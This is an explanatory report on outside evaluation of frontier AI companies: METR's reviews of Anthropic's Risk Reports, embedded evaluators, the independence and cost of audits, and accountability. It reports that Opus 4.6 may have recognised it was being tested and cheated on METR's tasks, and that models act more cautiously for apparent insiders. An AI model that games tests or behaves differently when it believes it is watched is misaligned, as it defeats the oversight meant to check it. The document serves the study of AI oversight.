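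The Opus 4.6 review included two major disagreements. The first was about the model's goals. METR thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals. METR also pointed to less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, including cheating on METR's tasks. The second disagreement was about capability, because Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not do too much by itself.

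The same survey was the main evidence in the section on automated research. It asked employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so even if every employee had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

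Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

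METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the Risk Report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it was automating dangerous research. In its sabotage review, METR had also drawn some confidence from uneventful public use.

This is useful evidence about a model already in use, but it does not exist before a release. If METR had reviewed the same Risk Report before Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it would probably have asked for much more information, and might have disagreed with the conclusion. One model's public use is also weak evidence about a more capable successor. For example, METR's review of the automated research section did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

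In the pilot, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, a good way to look for inconsistencies, but managed to speak to only one. For the survey, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It did not review the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

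Anthropic could redact confidential information from the reviews, and for the two in 2026 it also had a general right to veto publication. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR reworded one minor point in the March review at Anthropic's request and reported no redactions in the May review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

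METR wrote two versions of each 2026 review. The first covers the report as METR originally received it, and the second accounts for Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first version, which lets them see the original faults as well as the repairs.

The three reviews took about ten, four and nine weeks. Anthropic now asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, and two of these reviews would have missed that deadline.

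METR has also tried starting with the company instead of a particular release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered a fixed four-week period.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, partly to verify that developers were slowing down. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Krywko describes the terms in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, published by Scientific American that month. Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged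 or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

The combined schedule could work better with embedded evaluators, because they would not have to wait for the company to report each change. A METR researcher set a small precedent by spending weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, as METR (2026) describes in its June progress report.

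Access does not give evaluators the power to act. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have seen the security alert and disagreed with the advice to let the hacking test continue. Unless they could pause the test or reach someone who would, their disagreement might have made no difference until they published it.

The White House Accord, which both companies signed later that month, does not require auditors to work inside the company.

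Some auditors doubt that people can remain independent while working beside the staff they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to Friday drinks and come to see employees almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files can be as useless as none. Keeping evaluators away from staff to protect the evaluators' independence would therefore make their work much harder.

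Rotating evaluators every few months and having colleagues outside the company check their conclusions would help. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of Risk Reports also offer some protection. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers cannot be relatives or partners of Anthropic staff, or live with them. These rules would be a sensible minimum for embedded evaluators, but they do not cover the workplace friendships that worry Chiodo.

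Redactions could also limit what evaluators tell the public. Chiodo thinks reserving the right to withhold information undermines the proposal from the start, and Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. But companies have legitimate secrets, including details that would help an attacker. Letting evaluators say, as METR has, whether a redaction removed anything important to their conclusions gives readers some protection without revealing the secret.

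Models may behave differently for insiders. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Sampling real conversations would help, though Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warns that it cannot reveal new problems before they happen.

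### Cost and duplicated work

Combining the checks will cost more than choosing one. Suppose Larkfield pays $1 million for an annual audit, $200,000 for each of six release reviews and $300,000 for monitoring. The total is $2.5 million, or about 0.13% of its $2 billion revenue. The same programme would take a quarter of a start-up's $10 million revenue, so a smaller company would need fewer or lighter checks, depending on what its systems can do.

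Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly assess that role's work. If three separate teams each needed this range of skills, they would soon compete for the same few specialists.

Examiners can avoid some duplicated work by sharing evidence. Gomez and colleagues think joint planning and a common body of evidence could save effort in a combined internal audit. For example, Larkfield's release reviewers could use the same access logs as the annual auditors, and the company could schedule most governance work between launches. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, provided it justifies the grouping.

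Sharing too much evidence makes the checks less independent. If two checks each miss 20% of unsafe releases, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. If both rely on the same incomplete log, they may miss the same 20%. Examiners can share routine records, but at least one should collect the most important evidence separately.

### Who answers for the whole

When there are several examiners, each may assume another has dealt with a problem. Larkfield's model testers might leave the coding agent's permissions to the release reviewers, who might assume the annual auditors have covered them. The Boeing 737 MAX went through several approvals without anyone submitting an assessment of its faulty control system as a whole.

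Anthropic's policy makes it clear who decides, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve each Risk Report. Since July 2026 Anthropic has been free to give different sections of a report to different outside reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes sense because a biologist may know little about automated research, but it also means that no outsider has to judge whether the sections add up to a sound case.

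Larkfield could reduce this problem by keeping a single list of its validity conditions, with the name of the person responsible for watching each one. One outside reviewer would read all the findings together and look for anything no examiner had covered. A senior executive would then sign the combined case for each release and remain responsible for it, even if every examiner had approved their own part.
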